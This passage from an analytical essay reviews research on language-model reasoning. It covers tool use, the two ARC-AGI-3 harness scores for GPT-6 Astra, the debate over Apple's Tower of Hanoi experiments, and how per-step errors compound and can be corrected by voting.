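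Models can also call a tool and ignore what it returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that had tools for working with images, and used interventions to separate answers that depended on a tool's output from those that didn't. In some cases the models called tools but didn't use the evidence, and in others they used it but planned their calls badly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of cases in which tool use was well calibrated. The result may not apply to calculators, since a single number is easier to use than an image, but it shows that a higher average score doesn't establish that a model is using its tools sensibly.

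Some evidence also supports the Apple researchers' view that tools raise scores without improving reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that a code interpreter raised models' accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models often reasoned less deeply with the interpreter than without it. Their reasoning also became less coherent the more often they called it. The paper calls this "Tool-Induced Myopia", meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

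A model might be asked whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A program that checked 0 to 39 would find a prime each time, and a model that stopped there would answer yes. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The program's arithmetic would be correct, and the model's mistake would be treating a finite check as a proof. Shallow reasoning would do much less harm in a payroll calculation, where only the sum is needed.

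These findings are a reason to give a system credit for a tool only when the system decides when to use the tool and checks the result. The check has to take less work than doing the whole calculation by hand, or the tool would be pointless. A person who enters 48,317 × 2,906 into a calculator might note that the answer should be somewhat below 150 million (50,000 × 3,000) and should end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42. The correct answer, 140,409,202, passes both checks. If she had typed an extra zero at the end of either number, the answer would have failed both.

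This standard seems the most useful of the three for judging general intelligence, because it gives credit for recognizing a weakness and dealing with it. It is stricter than testing the finished product, and perhaps too strict for someone who only wants correct payslips. If a company's filter sends every sum to a calculator, employees are paid correctly whether or not the model chose to use the calculator.

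### Do tool-using models vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus has since claimed that tool-using models vindicate neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit symbolic computation that he has long recommended. He is right in a broad sense, because when DeepSeek-R1 writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it, a network and a symbolic system together do something that the network failed to do alone.

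But if Marcus counts the interpreter as part of the system when he takes credit for the design, he should also count it when he judges how reliably the system computes. Failures without the interpreter are then failures of only one component. Marcus could reply, consistently with his earlier complaint, that a hybrid can be the right kind of design and still work badly because the network writes faulty code or none at all.

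Tool-using models also give only weak support to the strong version of his view, that engineers have to supply the symbolic machinery themselves. A Python interpreter is ordinary software that existed long before language models, and the networks learned to write Python during training.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system's strengths make up for serious weaknesses elsewhere. They warn that these can create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

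The paper's two main examples involve memory. In the first, developers make up for the lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text, such as all the code for a program, into the model's working memory. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds up weeks of information. In the second, the model searches a database for facts. This reduces false statements but doesn't give the model a store of its own experiences that it can keep updating.

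"A Definition of AGI" doesn't call a calculator a contortion, but it bars tools in its tests of arithmetic, short memory tasks and false statements. It allows search for questions about current affairs, so it doesn't apply a single boundary to the whole test. A well-educated adult follows the news, and a model without search has no information about events after its training.

One way to decide whether a workaround is a contortion is to look for a task where it fails but the missing ability wouldn't. A long document used in place of memory clearly fails on a project that lasts for weeks. It is harder to find such a task for a calculator. Noticing an absurd result still takes some feeling for numbers, but very little work requires multiplying five-digit numbers without any aid. A calculator therefore seems a much better substitute for mental arithmetic than a long document is for memory.

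Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They evidently don't object to added parts, as long as the resulting system has the full ability rather than an imitation that works only under favourable conditions.

### Astra's two scores

The highest scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar video games, depend heavily on software other than calculators. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and several settings for how much reasoning the model does. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

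| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

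The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It keeps only the notes the model chooses to save between requests. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra learns and plays when it has to decide what to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning.

The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with this help. On the runs where both harnesses solved the game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and was about 3.7 times as fast.

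The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this makes little difference, since the gap is still 36 percentage points at maximum effort. Mixing harnesses across models is a more serious mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

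Neither score measures the model alone, since even the standard harness stores the model's notes. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The case for using the harness to compare models is strong, but it is less convincing as a requirement for AGI, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Someone who forgot everything except her notes after each move would probably have done worse. The adapter is closer to the conditions people played under in this respect, and it doesn't supply solutions to particular games.

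The claim that Astra matches people also depends on the adapter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That figure comes from running Astra with the adapter at maximum effort, where it used on average about 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

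ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. Astra built different tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, model the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against the game's actual outcomes. Nobody had given it a maze solver, so this comes close to a system that chooses its own tools and checks the results. ARC Prize attributes the performance to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad. A fair comparison would have to give those people a computer and time to program it.

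## What did the Tower of Hanoi experiments show?

Without tools, the reasoning models of early 2025 could usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but not with ten. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported this in June 2025 and later revised their paper in response to critics. The critics mostly accept the scores for this puzzle but dispute why the models failed. They have blamed limits on answer length, randomness in how models pick words, and a tendency to give up on long lists. They also found that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution.

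### How Apple ran the tests

The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks, whose questions often end up in training data. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better on the 2025 questions than on those from 2024, but models did worse, possibly because they had already seen some of the older questions. Researchers can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

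The researchers tested five reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort and at high effort, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. For comparison, they ran Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of each puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

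The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi gave the rules, a solved example with three disks, and a format for listing the moves. A program extracted the list from the answer and replayed it in a simulator, which checked each move against the rules. An attempt failed if any move was illegal, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

The other puzzles worked the same way. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and no checker can move backwards. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver can move only the top block of a stack.

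| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where the models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, N disks | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, N a side | (N + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, N pairs | Grows roughly in line with N | Mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, N blocks | Grows roughly in line with N | Completely by 30 blocks |

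The number of moves doesn't predict difficulty across different types of puzzle. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet consistently failed at River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. They therefore mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

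### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds failed. The researchers also gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which allowed the standard models more attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. The results followed the same pattern.

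The researchers also looked for candidate solutions in Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. In one example with two disks, Claude found the three-move answer and then went through it six more times, partly because it thought the description of the goal contained a typo. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late. With eight or more disks, its reasoning almost never contained one.

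One of the River Crossing examples is more troubling. With only two pairs, Claude repeatedly rejected legal crossings, then missed a real violation and presented an incorrect answer as correct. The instructions had illustrated the answer format with a valid solution to a two-pair puzzle, which Claude could have copied.

The models often made their first illegal move surprisingly early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks. The first 63 moves of the standard solution only shift the top six disks, so the models were failing inside a six-disk puzzle, which they could often solve on its own. Some attempts at twelve disks also failed before move 50, although attempts at ten disks got past move 100. Individual moves seem to have become more error-prone when the whole puzzle was larger, and the models didn't simply fail after a fixed number of moves.

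As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens at first, then fewer as the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, although most models were still well below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues say this suggests a "fundamental scaling limitation", but the token counts alone don't show why the models stopped early.

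### Supplying the algorithm

In another experiment, the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, which for the Tower of Hanoi was the recursive procedure in pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program). They expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than discovering one. But accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

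Goedecke (2025) points out in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the method appears many times in training data, so the models may already have known it, and putting it in the prompt adds little. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they got the same result with Checker Jumping, a puzzle whose method the models seem less likely to have memorized.

That reply is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the Checker Jumping algorithm is a brute-force search that tries possible moves in order and backs up when it gets stuck. With four checkers a side, it would start by sliding all the red checkers one space to the right, which leaves no legal move. A model that followed it would still have to search through many dead ends itself, so the Checker Jumping experiment doesn't test whether models can carry out a known series of steps.

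The Tower of Hanoi result does test that. Goedecke's objection supports part of Apple's interpretation, because if the models had already learned the method, they must have failed either by making mistakes in carrying it out or by not attempting it.

### Did the models run out of space?

The best-known reply to Apple came from Alex Lawsen, who wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), he argues that the models appeared to fail at reasoning because the length of their answers was limited. He estimates that writing out one move takes about 10 tokens, which gives the following totals.

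| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

With eight disks, a model could write out the full list of moves ten times while thinking and still have more than half its tokens left. The estimate seems sound, since *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) independently uses about 12 tokens per move, or 3,060 for eight disks.

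Lawsen reached a different conclusion in his first version because he assumed that a model would write out the full list of moves so far after every move, which would take more than 300,000 tokens for eight disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and he concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much space they have.

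The original objection holds for the largest towers. A full list of moves for thirteen disks can't fit within the token limit, and Apple's first version went up to twenty disks, according to Goedecke. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed every size above twelve. Even twelve disks are too many for a model that follows the prompt exactly, because the prompt asks for a complete list in both the reasoning and the final answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens in total.

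Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by dividing the puzzle into stages. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Although no single answer had to be long, the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above.

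In another experiment, two copies of the model took turns, with a shared memory. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal.

This was a small experiment on one model. The staged version may also be harder in one respect, because each request starts partway through and the model has to work out how far the solution has got. Still, the experiment and the token counts together make answer length a poor explanation for failures at eight disks.

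### Puzzles with no solution

The mistake in River Crossing was more serious. With a boat that holds k people, the puzzle can be solved only if k is at least 4 or there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. The models scored zero on these puzzles whatever they answered. Lawsen says they lost points for correctly recognizing that there was no solution, though he doesn't quote an answer in which a model did so.

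Shojaee and colleagues have removed these cases. They write that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is an indirect way of saying that six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. They add that their conclusion doesn't depend on these cases, because performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a boat that holds two is enough and the solution takes 11 crossings.

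That is a fair defence of the scores for the models they tested, but the result doesn't extend to all reasoning models of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people, and ran each ten times. The model had little trouble when the boat held two or four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

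The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple repeated solution. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, returning together for the next. This never separates an actor from her agent, and it takes 197 crossings. A model that has found this pattern only needs to keep count of the pairs.

The model that failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles needing 255 moves could write out nearly 200 crossings correctly, so a long answer alone isn't enough to make it fail. The difference is probably how much the model has to keep track of. In the crossing puzzle, the next step depends only on whose turn it is, while in the Tower of Hanoi it also depends on where the disks are.

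Lawsen also objects to the instructions for Blocks World. He quotes a prompt that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, although Apple accepted any legal solution. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large case. A model that took the instruction literally would have attempted a much harder problem than the one Apple scored. The prompt in the revised paper doesn't contain the word "minimum", though the main text still uses it to describe the goal. This inconsistency makes the Blocks World scores hard to interpret but doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

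### Was it bad luck in choosing words?

Models normally pick tokens partly at random, so one unlucky choice could ruin a long list of moves. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it did slightly worse. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero but solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with normal sampling.

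Randomness therefore wasn't the main cause, at least for R1. But the test doesn't rule out small errors building up over a long answer, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Did the models give up?

When Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 some of Apple's prompts, he noticed that its approach changed with the number of disks, which the scores don't record. With ten disks, R1 correctly worked out early in its reasoning that the solution takes 1,023 moves. It then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and spent its effort looking for a shortcut. With fewer disks, it wrote that the job would be tedious but did it anyway.

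He concludes that past eight or nine disks, the test measures whether the model can invent a way to avoid working through the moves, rather than whether it can work through them. This would also explain why the models used fewer thinking tokens on larger puzzles. Lawsen cites a similar case from an X user, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

The explanation is convincing for ten disks and more, but less convincing at the point where the collapse begins. Goedecke could read only R1's reasoning, and he says he would change his mind if other models behaved differently. Apple's simulator found illegal moves at around move 40 or 50 of the eight-disk puzzle, so some models had started listing moves and made mistakes. Apple's researchers also say they excluded answers that didn't contain a list of moves in the right format. If that filter worked, outright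 refusals didn't count as failures, though a list that broke off early might have.

The other puzzles are a further problem for this explanation, since 11 crossings are few enough to write out. Goedecke acknowledges in a note added to his post that this is the best counter-argument he received.

A middle position seems more likely, in which models attempt the puzzle but skip the written work that would have kept them accurate. Readers of Lawsen's comment observed that on large towers, models tend to go straight to the final list of moves without writing out the position after each one. A model that does this has to infer where every disk is from all the moves so far, and could easily lose track. Nobody tested this explanation in the studies discussed here, but one could do so by requiring the model to write out the disks on all three pegs after every move.

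### Writing a program for fifteen disks

To test whether models knew the method without making them write out every move, Lawsen asked them for a short Lua program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

He gives no exact scores and says he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical result. He also calls the four "the same models", but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's study. Like Song and colleagues' Python results, the test suggests that the models had the method in some usable form, perhaps from memory, but not that they could have carried out the moves themselves.

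The comment is harder to judge because it spread widely as a refutation of Apple, but The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke. In a Bluesky thread, Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that what he intended as "obvious satire" turned out to look like the papers many people seriously submit.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus calls the comment error-ridden and treats the joke as a reason to dismiss it. He is right that people shouldn't have accepted it uncritically, and its original argument about output limits was wrong. But an argument can be correct even if its author meant it as a joke. The study did include impossible puzzles, as Kellogg also notes, and Apple changed it because of them. Marcus's update doesn't mention these puzzles and concludes that the Apple paper "still looks to be basically correct".

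### What newer models do

Researchers have since run similar tests with newer models and more kinds of puzzle. *BeyondBench*, by Srivastava and colleagues, addresses some of the objections to Apple's method. It includes the Tower of Hanoi among 44 tasks and leaves out any puzzle whose shortest solution wouldn't fit in a model's output. It also starts the disks in random positions, so a model can't just recite the standard solution. Across 101 models, accuracy still fell sharply as problems got harder. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell by 16.81% without tools, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano by 43.95%. These figures combine many tasks, so they don't show how GPT-5 did on the Tower of Hanoi.

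In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report the same general pattern as Apple. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and common errors included breaking the rules and losing track of the position.

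Their interpretation goes further than their method allows. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, but any declining curve has a steepest part, even a gentle one. They also assume that a model using a real algorithm would get worse gradually, while one relying on learned shortcuts would fail suddenly. But they note that a small, constant chance of error on each move would also produce a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because every extra disk doubles the length of the solution. So a sudden collapse doesn't show whether a model is using an algorithm or shortcuts.

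*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports the tests with the most recent models ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). Its task differs from Apple's puzzles but also requires a chain of dependent steps. The depths tested, 15, 127 and 255, happen to match the number of moves needed for four, seven and eight disks. The table gives the number of correct answers without tools.

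| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Every request at the two greater depths finished, so technical failures don't explain the scores. In one comparison, 44 of 50 answers (88%) were correct with tools, even counting unfinished requests as wrong, compared with 1% without tools.

These scores show that much newer models can still fail at long chains of exact steps, but not how many disks those models could manage. Each problem came with 32 labelled examples, so some failures may have come from misreading the examples rather than from errors in carrying out the steps. The models' training data also likely covers the Tower of Hanoi much better than this task.

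### What survives

Apple's main result for the Tower of Hanoi has held up. Without tools, reasoning models of 2025 began to fail at seven or eight disks, long before they reached their token limits. Supplying the algorithm or removing the randomness didn't prevent the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about the same size in a different set-up. So did the models that Song and colleagues tested without Python, which solved no towers of nine or more disks.

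The evidence fits a failure to execute the method much better than a failure to know it. Models could write a correct program for towers far larger than any they could solve move by move. Shojaee and colleagues' claim that these models had trouble with exact computation is therefore well supported. Their broader claim, that the models lack generalizable reasoning, depends on the other puzzles, which support it only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at River Crossing, the Blocks World instructions may have been misleading, and the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was a search rather than a solution.

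The falling token counts are real too, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found a similar drop. But Goedecke's observations suggest a simpler explanation than a fundamental limit: models trained to give useful answers tend not to attempt a thousand tedious steps. If he is right, further training could change this, and he expects it would.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The figure of eight disks applies to models from the first half of 2025 and doesn't establish the limit of current ones.

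## How do errors build up over a long task, and can they be corrected?

A small chance of error on each move makes a long solution likely to fail. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has a 93% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes 7 moves. With eight disks and 255 moves, its chance is under 8%.

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task has T steps, a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all T right is p^T.

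The results of Shojaee and colleagues at Apple allow a rough test of this formula. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of their eight-disk puzzles. If p^255 = 0.182, then p is about 0.9933, which means R1 would make about one mistake in every 150 moves. The same p can be used to predict R1's success rate for any other number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
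| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (used to find p) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. The success rate falls from 66% with six disks to 3% with nine, even though the model is just as accurate on each move.

The prediction fits R1's collapse at nine disks. At the predicted 3% success rate, 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. The fit at seven disks is worse. In the separate test by Song and colleagues, R1 solved seven disks without tools in all five attempts, which would happen only about 1.4% of the time if its success rate were the predicted 43%.

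But the 18.2% is a rough estimate. Four successes in 22 attempts would give that figure, and with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The prediction for seven disks would then range from 23% to 64%, and at 64% five successes in a row aren't so surprising. R1's success rate falls a little faster than a constant error rate predicts, but the results don't rule out a constant error rate.

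Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clearer exception. Shojaee and colleagues describe its accuracy at five disks as near-perfect. If that means 95%, a constant error rate per move would give it about a 66% chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle, but it almost never solved it. Its individual moves must have become less accurate as the puzzle grew.

The timing of the first mistakes supports the same conclusion. At R1's estimated error rate, half of the failed attempts at eight disks would go wrong by about move 79. Across the models in the Apple study, the first mistakes typically came earlier, around move 40 or 50. If a model went wrong by move 45 in half its attempts and had the same error rate on five-disk puzzles, it would solve only 62% of them.

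A constant error rate can explain why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. If Claude made an error on one move in 150, about 28% of attempts at either size would fail within 50 moves, and about half would get past move 100. A few such reversals would therefore occur by chance, so they are weaker evidence of inconsistent reasoning than the comparison between five and eight disks.

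### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

To solve the Tower of Hanoi, a model has to know the method, keep track of the disks and make the moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to isolate execution. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their values to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" is worth −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18. The model is given the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to look up numbers and add them.

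They begin with the same formula as above, turned around. If p^H = s, then a model can complete H steps with success rate s, where:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. This improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps and looks like diminishing returns, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The "illusion" in the paper's title is the impression of slow progress that short tests can give.

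The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. In the first experiment, they received one word per turn and had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had gotten every turn right less than half the time. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

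One possible cause was the growing length of the text, and another was the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect when the history was fully correct, but they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

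Larger models were just as susceptible to self-conditioning. Asking models to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the text helped. Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new turn.

Self-conditioning can explain at most part of the Tower of Hanoi failures. It makes a model more likely to make mistakes after it has already made one, but Apple's simulator failed an attempt at its first illegal move. Self-conditioning could have contributed to that move only if the model had already slipped in its written reasoning or made a legal move that led away from the goal.

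In another experiment, the models received all the words at once. The table shows how many additions four leading models of 2025 could do in a single answer and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate per step that this would imply if the rate were constant.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
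| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Error rates depend on both the model and the kind of step, so results on one task don't establish a general maximum number of steps. GPT-5 kept a running total for more steps than an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, but this doesn't show that it could solve the puzzle, which requires remembering where every disk is instead of a single number. Even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, without tools, nearly always failed at 127-step chains on a different task.

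### What written steps add

Models that had to give the total immediately did far worse. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large, couldn't reliably manage more than six additions, while R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

The design of a transformer may explain this. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so if it has to answer immediately, all the work must fit into those layers, however long the problem is. Writing intermediate results lets it read them back and continue, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the problem.

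William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, whom Sinha and colleagues cite, made this idea mathematically precise. Under their assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can compute only what a highly parallel machine could compute in a fixed number of stages. A transformer that writes an intermediate step for each step of a computer program can in principle imitate the program. These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, and don't establish that training will find that setting or how often a trained model will make errors.

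Limits of this kind don't explain the failures at eight disks. The models there could write as many steps as they needed, and the standard solution doesn't require a long chain of reasoning for each move. You can find which disk moves by writing the move number in binary, counting the zeros at the end and adding one. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so it moves disk 3. A similar rule gives the pegs. Sinha and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their sums could in theory be done in parallel, so the poor results without written steps reflect what current models have learned as well as what their design allows.

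### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model would have essentially no chance of finishing at R1's estimated accuracy, or even at 99.99% per move. But Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they got a language model to make every move correctly. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and gave it no code interpreter.

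They made three changes to the way the model worked:

1. Each call to the model asked for a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.
2. The surrounding software asked for the same move several times and took a vote.
3. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, without trying to repair them. In this experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

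The strategy matters because the model is never given the full history. In a standard method for an even number of disks, the solver alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A solver who knows the current position and the previous move can continue correctly. With the recursive method, a solver who starts in the middle has to work out which subtask is under way, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had to do in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' staged test.

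In the voting, the software kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative. Take any series of votes that the wrong answer wins, with j votes for the right answer and j + k for the wrong one. Swapping every vote turns it into a series that the right answer wins. The first series has probability p^j (1 − p)^(j+k) and the second has probability p^(j+k) (1 − p)^j, so the first is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the second. Because every losing series pairs with a winning one in this way:

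chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to an error rate of one in 1,000 per answer, which is about what the researchers observed.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong choices per move | Chance of a perfect 20-disk solution | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% | 2 |
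| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 3 |

Tripling the number of calls, to a little over three million, raises the chance of success from zero to nearly 100%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes for each move. According to their analysis, the lead needed for a given chance of overall success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

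Asking for one move per call is essential to keeping the cost down. If a call covers 500 moves and the model is 99% accurate on each, fewer than one answer in 100 will be completely right. By the researchers' formula, the whole solution would then cost more than 100 times as much as with single moves. The same buildup of errors may also explain why voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. They applied it to finished answers to long sums, after each attempt had already had many chances to go wrong.

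Voting works only if the mistakes are largely independent. If a model gave the same wrong answer to a position 60% of the time, voting until one answer led by three would choose the right move only 23% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Before the full run, the researchers tried 10,000 random moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. The full run had more repeated mistakes than chance would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding suspicious answers reduced repeated mistakes, and the researchers think this step may be critical to the method.

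They also found that the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks increased. This suggests that Claude's moves in the Apple study became less accurate because it had to manage a large puzzle in one long answer, not because a move on a large tower is harder in itself. The comparison isn't exact, since the two studies used different models and strategies.

The experiment is strong evidence that execution errors can be corrected without a better model. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed the position to the next step. A short program could also have produced the same moves in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a task that can be divided into steps small enough for the model to get right, and that some important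 problems may not be divisible in this way. They report promising early results with a version in which the model breaks up long multiplications itself.

### From puzzles to real work

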